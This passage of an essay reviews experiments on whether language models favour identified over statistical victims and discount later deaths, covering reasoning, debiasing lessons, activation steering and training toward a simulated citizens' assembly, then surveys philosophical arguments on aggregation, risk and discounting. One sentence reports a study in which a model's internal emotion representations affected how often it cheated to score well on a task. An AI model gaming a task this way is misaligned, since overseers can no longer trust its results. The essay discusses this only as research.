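Training a model to reason may have a different effect from asking it to reason. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, from the same base model as V3, so comparing the two is another rough test. In experiment 1, R1 gave $1.52 less than V3 to the child but only 51 cents less to the statistical victims, which is closer to what Small and colleagues found in people.

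GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reason before they answer, and all three gave more to the child, which counts against Raiyan's conclusion that reasoning models reverse the effect. Like the Llama comparison, the DeepSeek comparison is weak because it covers only one pair of models, and their later training differed in more than one way.

Reasoning seems more helpful when a model's answers are inconsistent. To measure omission bias, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to. In the other, the friend will do it unless told to stop. A model that answers "no" both times when asked whether to speak up lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it seems to be choosing inaction rather than an outcome.

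Eight models did this in about 30 percent of the dilemmas on average. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 percent for the 70B version. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering lowered the rate and made their answers more consistent, but some models also became more likely to answer "yes" both times, which is just as inconsistent.

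A model can favour identified victims and still be perfectly consistent, so there is less reason to expect reasoning to remove that preference. The effect of reasoning on patience varies between models, since it moved the two Qwen models' switching points in opposite directions.

### Feelings, arithmetic and lessons

In experiment 5, Raiyan gave models warm-up questions like those Small and colleagues used. The models gave the child an average of $3.35 after questions about feelings and $2.84 after arithmetic. Donations to statistical victims hardly changed. Raiyan says arithmetic reduced the effect by 84 percent, but neither this experiment nor the original had a neutral condition.

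Two of the other experiments used the same basic prompt without a warm-up, so they offer a rough baseline. The child received $2.94 in one and $3.00 in the other. Compared with these figures, the questions about feelings raised donations by 35 to 41 cents and arithmetic lowered them by 10 to 16 cents, so most of the difference between the two warm-ups probably came from the questions about feelings.

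Experiment 2 tested whether models change their donations when they learn about the identifiable victim effect. About half of the 3,798 prompts included a version of the short lesson from the Rokia research. After the lesson, donations to the child changed by less than a cent, but donations to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents.

This is the reverse of the human result, though Raiyan describes it as a close replication. In people, the lesson cut donations to Rokia by more than half and left donations to statistical victims about the same. The only similarity is that the lesson made both people and models less generous overall. Only GPT-OSS-20B responded as people did, giving less to the child and no less to the statistical victims.

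Raiyan's summary table lists a reduction in *d* from 0.35 to 0.19 after the lesson, but the wider gap implies an increase to about 0.5. The table may contain the wrong figure, because the text gives 0.19 as the size of the fall in donations to statistical victims.

The lesson may have backfired because the prompt instructed the models to answer as a person would. Given a lesson that statistics seldom move people, a model playing a person could reasonably give less in response to statistics. Repeating the experiment without the role would test this explanation.

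In experiment 3, the prompts gave the lesson in three forms. One said that people react more to individuals, and another said that they react less to statistics. The third called the habit irrational and told the model to give where the money would do the most good. The effect was similar in all three (*d* = 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27), although the third form raised donations overall. The role cannot easily explain the effect under the third form, which told the models how to behave. However, the two appeals never appeared together, so the models had little basis for making their donations consistent.

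Warnings have mixed effects on other biases too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models on several kinds of bias, none of which involved victims. Warnings made the models' choices depend much less on the order of the options, but made the models slightly worse at judgments prone to errors such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

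Users would do better to ask the model for the comparison directly. An official choosing between the child and the well covers could ask how many deaths each option would prevent, how certain that estimate is and what each option costs. Experiment 6 suggests that such a request can close the gap, whereas telling the model about the bias could widen it.

### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers that represent each token, and they are updated by each of the model's layers in turn. If a pattern in the activations controls a preference, changing that pattern should change the model's choices.

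Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for such a pattern in a version of Qwen3-4B. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the activations in one layer whether a text leaned towards the short or the long term. The best probe, at layer 26 of 36, was right 99.2 percent of the time, but a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

To find out which activations affected the model's choices, the researchers ran pairs of prompts with different time horizons. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how much the choice changed. They could repeat this for each layer and for separate components within it. In layer 24, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens had an especially large effect.

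Together, the methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, about half of the model, so they locate the preference only loosely. Many of these layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a probe to find the direction in the model's activations that separates the short term from the long term. To shift the preference, they added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model was running. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 77 percent. Subtracting the direction made the model favour the short term.

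The change also affected free text, where the model wrote more about strategy when pushed towards the long term and more about urgent problems when pushed the other way. The method worked best at layers 19 to 22 and was much weaker at layer 26, although the probes were most accurate there. The strongest result came at a strength of 50, but by 60 the text had deteriorated.

Giving more weight to the long term does not necessarily improve the model's judgment. Even without steering, this model often chose a payment that would arrive after the deadline, and steering it towards the long term could make that mistake more common. The main task was also financial. Adding the same direction while the model chooses between saving lives now and saving them in 25 years would show whether the same preference affects choices about both money and lives.

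Huang and colleagues altered activations in larger models and cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama 3.3 70B then scored almost as well as before on other tests, but Qwen2.5 72B's scores on them fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted errors of judgment.

A similar method could test whether something like distress makes models favour identified victims. Raiyan cites *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026), which found that a model's internal representations of emotions such as fear, distress and calm affected its behaviour, including how often it cheated to score well on a task. A representation of distress could therefore influence a model's donation, whether or not the model feels anything.

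But Anthropic's study did not test the identifiable victim effect, so it does not show that Rokia's letter activates the representation of distress more than the statistics do. To test this, researchers would have to measure that representation while a model reads each letter, then suppress it and see whether the gap in donations shrinks. This would provide much stronger evidence than the distress ratings in experiment 8.

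### Training towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, they drew six citizen profiles from US census data, including age, occupation, income and home state, and randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican. Llama 3.3 70B then played each citizen and voted for one of two outcomes.

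They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes. If a share *p* of the citizens chose outcome A, the training minimised

−*p* log P(A) − (1 − *p*) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. The formula is lowest when P(A) equals *p*. If four of the six citizens chose A, the model learned to choose A about two thirds of the time. A second term kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to what they had been, to protect its other abilities.

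After training on about 10,000 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of new questions, up from 73.2 percent. Its political preferences also became less one-sided. So fairly simple training can change a wide range of a model's stated preferences at once.

The test questions may not have differed much from the training questions, however. Mazeika and colleagues made all the questions by pairing 373 outcomes and set aside a fifth of the questions for the test, so most of the test questions were probably new pairings of outcomes the model had already seen in training. A harder test would use some outcomes that were left out of training. The researchers also did not report whether the training changed the model's exchange rates between lives or its discounting.

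Unlike in a real assembly, the members voted without discussing anything, and all of them were the same model playing different people. The model was also instructed not to make Democrats far left or Republicans moderate. The smaller model may therefore have learned Llama's portrayal of American voters as much as those voters' actual preferences.

Real citizens would make a better target, but their judgments have patterns of their own. A model trained to match the answers that Cropper and colleagues collected would discount later deaths as steeply as the respondents did, which would be an improvement only if people are right to discount them that steeply.

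## Is it wrong to favour identified victims?

Developers can probably train a model to stop favouring identified victims, but that would be an improvement only if the preference is a mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. They mostly argue from cases in which everybody at risk is already alive and all the deaths would come at about the same time, which makes those cases simpler than the child and the well covers.

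Suppose one person will certainly die today without an expensive rescue. For the same money, officials could protect a million other people from a hazard that gives each a three-in-a-million risk of dying today. The hazard would kill three people on average. The officials can afford only one of these measures.

### Counting expected deaths

The simplest argument for protecting the million is that every life counts equally, so the officials should choose the option with fewer expected deaths. Parfit (1978) defended the underlying idea in *Innumerate ethics*, arguing that each person's loss matters, so a rescuer who can save either one person or many should save the many. People may sometimes put themselves or their friends first, but a rescuer with nothing personal at stake has no such reason to favour the one. Officials and their advisers are usually in that position.

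Some philosophers reply that losses to different people do not add up, because nobody experiences the total. C. S. Lewis, whom Rüger (2018) quotes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, observed that when two people each have a toothache, nobody feels a pain twice as bad. Parfit answered that this confuses what a harm is like for the person who suffers it with how much it matters, so two deaths can be worse than one even though no single person suffers both.

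Favouring whoever is in danger now is also somewhat arbitrary. Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* describes a mine where the same money can either rescue a trapped miner or make the mine safer for a hundred others. If the mine stays unsafe, another miner is expected to end up in the same position. It is hard to see why the first miner should matter more than the second.

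*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a 2007 working paper, points out that learning who is at risk changes the economic value of a safety measure but not total expected welfare. Suppose a test shows which three of the million people would die without the programme. Those three would pay nearly everything they own for protection and the rest would pay nothing, so the total people would pay changes, but the programme still saves three lives.

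Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts instead from the idea that many wrongs are wrongs to somebody. If I feed you contaminated meat or ignore your SOS, I wrong you in particular. This could favour the rescue, because the trapped person can hold the officials to an obligation, whereas nobody can yet say which of the million the officials would be failing. Stefánsson mentions Hare as a possible defender of the preference for identified people. But an obligation does not seem to need a known victim. Someone who leaves broken glass in a playground does wrong before anyone can say which child will step on it.

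### Comparing complaints one at a time

The most developed defence of the rescue comes from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint on each side rather than adding complaints together. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to help is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of annoyed viewers do not outweigh the worker, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong.

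The strength of a person's complaint is less obvious when they might not be harmed. Ex ante contractualists judge it by the person's prospects beforehand, so they multiply the harm by its probability. Ex post contractualists judge it by what will actually happen to people. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version.

Frick's main argument, as Rüger sets it out, concerns a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand would die. If a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 (0.999 × 10) to each child and the first is worth 8. Anyone who cared about only one of the children would choose the second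 for that child. Frick concludes that officials may choose it for all of them, since they can tell each child that they did what was best for that child. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, similarly argues that if it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, it is fine to do so for a whole group.

The rescue is different because the trapped person and the million want different things, so Frick compares their claims. If the trapped person's claim has a strength of 1, each of the million has a claim of 0.000003. If only one of the million were at risk, the officials should obviously carry out the rescue. Putting the other 999,999 at risk as well makes nobody's claim stronger, so if claims cannot be added together, the officials should still carry it out.

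However, the same reasoning works for any number of people. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between saving Ted, a Californian, and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand risk of being picked, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. In a more extreme version, saving Ted's left hand takes priority over saving a trillion lives, provided that the lottery picks the victims from a large enough population. Francis thinks these conclusions are plainly false.

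Frick accepts that comparing claims can justify too many deaths. In his version of the mine, he would save one trapped miner even if this led to two expected deaths, but he thinks that at some number, perhaps around twenty, the loss of life becomes too great. He therefore adds a second principle, about people's wellbeing, which can override the first. Francis objects that if the second principle handles these cases correctly, the first is unnecessary. That doesn't seem to follow, since the first might still explain why two expected deaths are not enough to rule out the rescue. But as Stefánsson points out, Frick gives no rule for weighing the two principles, so it is unclear whether he would still save the miner if the number of expected deaths were three.

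### "Somebody will die"

Ex post contractualists reply that a small risk to each person can still make it nearly certain that someone will die. If a million people each face an independent risk of three in a million, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will die. That person will lose as much as the trapped person would, however small the risk was beforehand.

Turning this reply into a decision is harder than it looks. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests that an ex post contractualist might rank the million by how badly they will fare, without knowing who will fill each place, and discount the complaint for each place by the chance that its occupant will survive.

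| Place in the ranking | Chance of death | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second worst-off | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Third worst-off | 0.58 | 2.33 |
| Fourth worst-off | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| All the rest | 0.32 | 3.00 |

The million people's chances of dying add up to three expected deaths. But an ex post contractualist who compares only the strongest complaint on each side would still choose the rescue, because the complaint on that side has a strength of 1 and the strongest on the other has 0.95. The contractualist would favour the million only if the other complaints counted too. Scanlon lets the number of people decide when the strongest complaints are equally strong, which they would be if a lottery were certain to kill exactly three people. It would be strange for the choice to depend on a 5 percent chance that nobody dies.

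Rüger, who defends the ex post approach, suggests considering how likely it is that enough people will die to outweigh the one. The chance of at least two deaths is 80 percent here, and about 60 percent in Frick's mine. This makes the case for the million fairly strong, although Rüger does not say how high the chance has to be.

The ex post approach also seems to prohibit too much. Francis gives the example of vaccinating a hundred million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, using a vaccine that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but about a hundred children will die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child who merely catches the disease. Fried (2012) argues more generally in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that forbid adding up harms would rule out all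 action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

### Who accepts the risk, and when?

The ex ante view has the opposite problem, because it can approve a series of policies that together kill many people. Suppose a government adopts a thousand policies, each giving a million people a small benefit and a three-in-a-million risk of death. If the benefit is worth the risk to each person, nobody has a complaint against any of the policies, even though together they kill about 3,000 people.

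An ex ante contractualist can reply that each person receives a thousand benefits in return for a total risk of about 0.3 percent, and that this may be a good trade-off, like the ones people accept when they drive. But this reply does not address what anyone owes the 3,000 victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, an article on these everyday risks, argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims should receive compensation.

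The reply also fails for repeated rescues, because the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. Suppose that every year in a town of a million people, one random resident gets trapped and a separate hazard kills three others on average. Each resident's yearly risk of death is three in a million if the town always pays for the rescue, and one in a million if it always pays for removing the hazard instead. Before anyone is trapped, every resident should prefer the rule of removing the hazard, but once someone is trapped, the ex ante view implies that the town should break that rule and pay for the rescue.

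Francis credits the philosopher Michael Otsuka with a closely related point. Even people who refuse to add up claims could defend a policy of saving the greater expected number, because the policy is in everyone's interest beforehand. So the ex ante view supports the rescue only if "beforehand" means after the accident. The argument depends on people facing similar risks. If only miners ever get trapped and only office workers benefit from the safety programme, the miners have no reason to agree to the policy.

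### Victims who are doomed but unknown

Frick measures risk by what the decision-maker knows. Rüger's main objection is a case in which a villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, twenty-five made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary glass box, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, leaving each hostage in them with a minor but permanent disfigurement.

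If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would protect her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why hiding who is in each box should change what you ought to do, and it is hard to disagree.

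Steuwer avoids this result by discounting a person's complaint only when the outcome is still open. If it is already settled who will die, that person has a full complaint, even if nobody can yet say who it is. Steuwer gives the example of a dust cloud over California that would kill the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition. That resident has as strong a complaint as someone whose name everybody knows. If a roulette wheel picked the victim after the decision instead, each Californian would have only a very weak complaint.

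In the contaminated medicine example, three patients are already ill but nobody has tested them, so on Steuwer's view each has the same claim as an identified victim. On the same view, officials in the million-person example should choose the rescue if the three deaths are still a matter of chance, but if the victims already carry a fatal gene, the officials must weigh three full claims against one. Officials will rarely know which is true, and it seems odd that they should have to study genetics or physics before deciding whether three lives outweigh one.

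A more recent defence depends on whether the potential victim exists. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares two acts that carry the same risk of killing someone. One is firing a revolver once at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded. The other is destroying a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box rather than fire the revolver, because contractualists owe justification only to actual people and the box may be empty. On this account, being identified matters only as a sign that there is someone to whom we owe a justification.

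Zameska acknowledges the awkward consequence that the argument seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people. The argument also offers little support for the rescue in the million-person example, where everyone at risk certainly exists. It is more relevant to people who do not yet exist.

### How much weight can concentrated risk have?

Someone can think that a person facing certain death has a special claim without giving that person absolute priority. Stefánsson proposes that an extra chance of survival usually matters more when it goes to someone whose chances are poor, much as an extra pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none.

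Stefánsson does not commit to a formula, but suppose the moral value of a survival chance *p* is its square root. Rescuing the trapped person raises *p* from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Protecting one of the million raises *p* from 0.999997 to 1, a gain of about 0.0000015, and a million such gains come to 1.5. The officials should still protect the million, but the advantage is 1.5 to 1 rather than the 3 to 1 they would get by counting expected deaths. With a cube root, the two options are almost exactly equal. No reasonable formula would favour rescuing one trapped miner over cutting the risk to each of ten million miners by ten percentage points, which would save a million lives on average.

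This approach gives less priority to identified victims in places where everyone is in danger. With the square root, an extra percentage point of survival is worth twice as much to somebody with a 25 percent chance of survival as to somebody who is almost certain to live. The approach is therefore relevant to Cohen and colleagues' question of whether poor countries should pay for expensive dialysis while most people who need blood-pressure medicine go without it. But Stefánsson also allows that an extra chance of survival may become more valuable again when a person is very close to certain survival. The million people in the example are that close, so the theory may not support the rescue even with a cube root.

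Norman Daniels, an editor of the volume by Cohen and colleagues, gives concentrated risk much less weight. Stefánsson reports that Daniels thinks it may break ties "but not do more". Daniels would allow the officials to choose the rescue if the programme for the million saved one life on average, but not if it saved three. He has also argued that when people reasonably disagree about how to ration health care, they should settle the matter through a fair and public process. That approach suits this dispute well, because reasonable people could disagree widely about how many expected deaths outweigh one certain death, and no formula seems likely to persuade them all.

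Doctors and officials often appeal instead to a duty of rescue, the idea that we must not abandon a person in immediate danger whom we could save. Moore's *Caring for Identified Versus Statistical Lives* discusses how Oregon's public health insurance refused a boy a transplant when the alternative was prenatal care for many women. The duty is easiest to accept when nobody else needs the money. It is terrible to walk past a drowning child to avoid getting wet, but an official who refuses a transplant to pay for prenatal care is saving other lives.

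The same disagreement appears in the debate on HIV. In *Given financial constraints, it would be unethical to divert antiretroviral drugs*, Macklin and Cowan argue against moving scarce drugs from treatment to prevention. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal asks whether fairness requires protecting people just because they are at high risk, when measures such as male circumcision may prevent more deaths for the same money but leave infected patients without hope.

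Other contributors to the volume disagree about what would make a defence of this preference acceptable. Dan Brock holds that any defence must be compatible with the equal worth of all lives. Michael Slote bases morality on empathy, which naturally responds more to a definite person in danger now than to an unspecified person in danger later. Stefánsson doubts that Slote's defence meets Brock's requirement, because some people arouse nobody's empathy, though their lives are worth no less.

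### Which parts of the effect do the defences cover?

The table compares the defences with three things that might lead someone to favour an identified victim. The middle column refers to the housing charity's letter. Donors gave more if the charity had already chosen a family than if it would choose one later.

| Defence | One certain death against three expected deaths | A family already chosen | A name, photograph or story |
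|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints discounted by what we know | Supports rescue, up to some number | No support | No support |
| Full complaints for victims already settled | Supports rescue if the three deaths are still open | Some support | No support |
| Extra weight for poor survival chances | Depends on the formula | Opposes it | No support |
| Concentrated risk as a tie-breaker | Opposes rescue | No support | No support |
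| Priority for people known to exist | Little support | No support | No support |
| Empathy | Supports rescue | Some support | Supports it |

The housing letter is a hard case for most of the defences because all four families existed, were equally in need and, as far as donors could tell, had the same prospects in both versions. If Stefánsson's idea extends from survival to housing, which he leaves open, donors should even have given more before the family was chosen, but they gave less. If each chance is valued at its square root, four families with a one-in-four chance each are worth 4 × √0.25 = 2, and one family certain of the house is worth 1.

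None of the arguments about risk can justify giving more because of a photograph. In Kogut and Ritov's research, the risk to the unidentified child was just as concentrated and certain as the risk to the child whose name and face the students saw, yet the students offered less for the unidentified child. Slote's appeal to empathy could justify the difference, but it would also seem to justify giving more to a child with an appealing face, which few people would defend.

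The preference for one sick child over eight is no easier to justify. All eight would die without the drug, so each had as strong a claim as the single child, and a contractualist who lets numbers break ties would help the group. The preference also disappeared when students saw both appeals together. The defences all concern what to do when claims conflict, so if concentrated risk had been the students' reason, it should have mattered most when they compared the two appeals.

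Even Jenni and Loewenstein's results on concentration do not quite match what Frick has in mind. In their road-safety example, thousands of drivers may use the interchange, and none of them faces certain death. Each driver's risk may be only slightly higher there than elsewhere, so a defence based on individual risk would justify only a slight preference for the interchange programme.

The experiments on language models have the same gap. No experiment so far has tested how models choose between preventing one certain death and removing a small risk to each of a million people, which is the choice where favouring the identified victim is easiest to defend. The models in Raiyan's study gave more to a patient with a full life story than to an unnamed patient in the same medical centre, and none of the arguments about risk supports giving more for that reason.

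## Should later lives, or additional lives, count for less?

The arguments about risk leave out time, but most of the deaths that the well covers would prevent are years away. Whether that delay matters depends on the reason for discounting later deaths. The formula that governments use combines several reasons, one of which has little to do with deaths.

### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually work out a discount rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

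r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate for money, δ is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra £100 does half as much good for somebody who already consumes twice as much. At 2 percent growth, people consume twice as much after 35 years, so £100 will then do as much good as £50 does now. Even someone who cares equally about people today and people in 35 years therefore has a reason to discount the £100.

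Economic growth is not a reason to discount deaths. A child who falls into a well in 35 years, in a country twice as rich, loses no less than a child trapped today. The UK government already leaves growth out of its discount rate for health. Its ordinary rate is 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for the risk of catastrophe and 2 for growth. The government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the health rate as 1.5 percent, on the grounds that the growth term is not relevant. Three deaths spread evenly over thirty years weigh as much as 1.9 deaths today at the ordinary rate and 2.4 at the health rate.

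Some well-known disputes about discounting are therefore less relevant to deaths than they seem. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, compares the discount rates that the economists Nicholas Stern (1.4 percent) and William Nordhaus (5 percent) used in their advice on global warming. Damage of $1 million a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $7,600 at Nordhaus's. But on the figures Greaves lists, pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates, and the growth term accounts for the rest.

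### A death in a hundred years

Even a low rate of pure time preference has a large effect over a long period. At 1 percent a year, a death in 100 years counts for 0.37 of a death today, and a death in 500 years for 0.007. The table shows how many later deaths equal one death today.

| Yearly rate | In 30 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 145 |
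| 1.5% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1,710 |
| 3% | 2.4 | 19 | 2.6 million |

Most moral philosophers who have discussed the question think lives should not count for less just because they come later. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, although we may be less certain how our actions will affect later people, or whether they will exist. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, but he still worked out its consequences in the second half of the paper.

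In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compares time with space. We often owe more to people who live near us, such as our families, but nobody thinks that the effects of our actions matter less at a rate of "n percent per yard". Parfit's main example is a radiation leak. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year outweighs about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit puts the figure at over a billion, which would take about 425 years.) Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen restated the case against discounting in 1992.

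Greaves describes another argument of Cowen's. Suppose that Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, perhaps because she is a frozen embryo. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and the choice affects nobody else, so it seems obvious that the later life is the better outcome. But if her life would be worth 80 now and 81 in a hundred years, a discount rate of 1 percent reduces the 81 to 30, which ranks the earlier life higher.

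If a discount rate of 1 percent a year also applies to the past, a death a hundred years ago was 2.7 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people will predictably regret their choices. A council using this rate would rather prevent one death now than two in a hundred years. Once the hundred years have passed, all three deaths count equally, and the council's successors will wish it had prevented the two.

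Pure time preference discounts the welfare of younger people who are already alive, not only of the unborn people in these examples. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) calculates that, at 3 percent a year and with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few people who accept that rate for the distant future would tell a grandchild that it applies to the two of them.

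### Partiality towards nearer generations

The best defence of pure time preference rests on how closely we are related to later people, not on the claim that they matter less. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* points out that a man can care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that she has a higher moral status. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. If we may favour close relatives, perhaps we may also give each generation a little less weight than the one before.

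Parfit had two objections to this idea. One was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. For example, a government should not move its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead of citizens. Mogensen replies that relationships seem to matter even then. Many people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would think differently if the one were their own child.

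Parfit also objected that the discount should level off. Perhaps our children should concern us more than our grandchildren, but it is hard to believe that the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. Mogensen accepts this and concludes that the discount rate should fall over time. Under a falling rate, later generations will disagree with our choices, but Mogensen sees nothing irrational in that, because they are different people with different relatives.

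Partiality is harder to explain for a whole society, since most future people will be strangers to any one of us. Mogensen imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. Each mother has one child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have reason to favour the next generation, whose members will be the children of people alive today.

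Even if this argument works, it justifies only limited discounting. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so our descendants should never count for less than living strangers. Discounting at 1.5 percent a year for 500 years would be acceptable only to someone who would put one member of their own group ahead of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers that excessive and suggests that no future person should count for less than 1/500 of a person today. At 1 percent a year, the discount would reach that limit after about 625 years.

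The argument has little force over the thirty years of the wells example, because most of the future victims would be children or grandchildren of people who live near the wells now. Many parents would give their own lives for their children. Mogensen also thinks that morality permits much more partiality than it requires, so a council that gave every child equal weight would be doing little wrong, if any. Only people with descendants have these reasons for partiality, so an outside adviser, human or machine, could at most consider those reasons on their behalf.

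Economists more often defend discounting as a way to avoid excessive sacrifice. Ramsey calculated that, without discounting, a family should save about £300 of a £500 income. Kenneth Arrow reached a similar figure, at least two thirds of income, and called the strain on the present generation unacceptable. In a lecture on discounting, Arrow describes generations that recognise a duty to treat everyone equally but do not feel obliged to sacrifice themselves completely.

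That description suggests a limit on what any generation must give up, which is different from a discount rate. Parfit shows the difference with a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe soon and a major one later. Both options require the same sacrifice from us, but a discount rate could still favour preventing the minor one. The wells example has the same structure, because the council spends $1 million either way. The trapped child would make a terrible sacrifice if the council chose the covers, but so would each of the later victims if it chose the rescue.

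A more technical argument is that benefits over an endless future can add up to infinity, which makes it impossible to rank some plans. Greaves cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small discount rate would solve this problem. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year would be enough, and would make no practical difference to how people compare deaths.

The fact that most people discount later deaths, as Cropper's respondents did, also does not settle whether those deaths should count for less. Parfit separates the question of whether a democratic government should follow the majority from whether the majority is right. For example, majority support for an aggressive war would not make the war just.

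### The chance that nobody will be there

Uncertainty is a good reason to give less weight to a predicted death, but it does not make the death itself less bad. Neither do the doubts that some of Cropper's respondents had about later programmes. Uncertainty also does not grow at a fixed rate, and Parfit notes that some predictions are more likely to be true of the more distant future. If boards over a well are sound today but will rot, a fall is more likely in year twenty than in year one, yet a fixed discount rate would treat the later danger as smaller.

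The most general uncertainty is whether there will be any people at all. If humanity has a constant chance *M* of dying out each year, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

(1 − *M*)^*t*

This has the same form as exponential discounting, so the two are easy to confuse. Stern rejected pure time preference but included a rate of 0.1 percent a year for the risk of extinction, which implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. At that rate, the three expected deaths in the wells example fall only to 2.96. The British allowance of 1 percent also covers lesser disasters. If all of it were for extinction, it would imply about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century.

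*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of extinction with each person's risk of death. For someone who cares only about their own life, the two risks are equally good reasons to prefer benefits sooner. For a family that cares about its descendants and stays the same size, births make up for deaths, so only the risk of extinction remains a reason to prefer benefits sooner. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it, because the future is then less likely to arrive.

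Whether that is right depends on what the money can achieve. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 100 years, and permanently lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about 11 years. If the risk is only 0.2 percent, the same reduction adds about 500 years. But a measure that eliminated the risk would be worth more when the risk was higher.

### People who would not otherwise exist

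Our choices also affect who will exist. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose people two centuries from now will live to 80 under a clean energy policy, while a different set of people will live to 60 under a dirty one. The dirty policy seems worse, but the people who die at 60 cannot complain that it shortened their lives, because without it they would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone the policy has harmed.

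Parfit thought the choice still matters morally, and few people disagree. One response is to judge the two outcomes by how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. Another is that a person can be harmed without being worse off than they would otherwise have been. Neither response gives a reason to care less about a death because it happens later.

The problem mostly doesn't arise with the well covers. A child born in year ten who falls in year fourteen loses a whole life, and a cover put on the day before would have saved that same child, so there is no need to compare the child's life with never having been born. Although Zameska's closed box might have been empty, some children will almost certainly live near the wells.

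Causing people to exist is different from protecting people who will exist. If a couple decides not to have a child, no child misses out on a life. Many people therefore think that we have no duty to create happy people, though we must protect those who will exist. They can consistently give full weight to a future child's death and none to a child never being conceived. Others think that a good life adds value to the world even if the person would not otherwise have existed. This disagreement hardly matters in the wells example, but it matters a great deal for extinction, which would kill everybody alive and prevent future people from being born.

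### How much could the far future outweigh?

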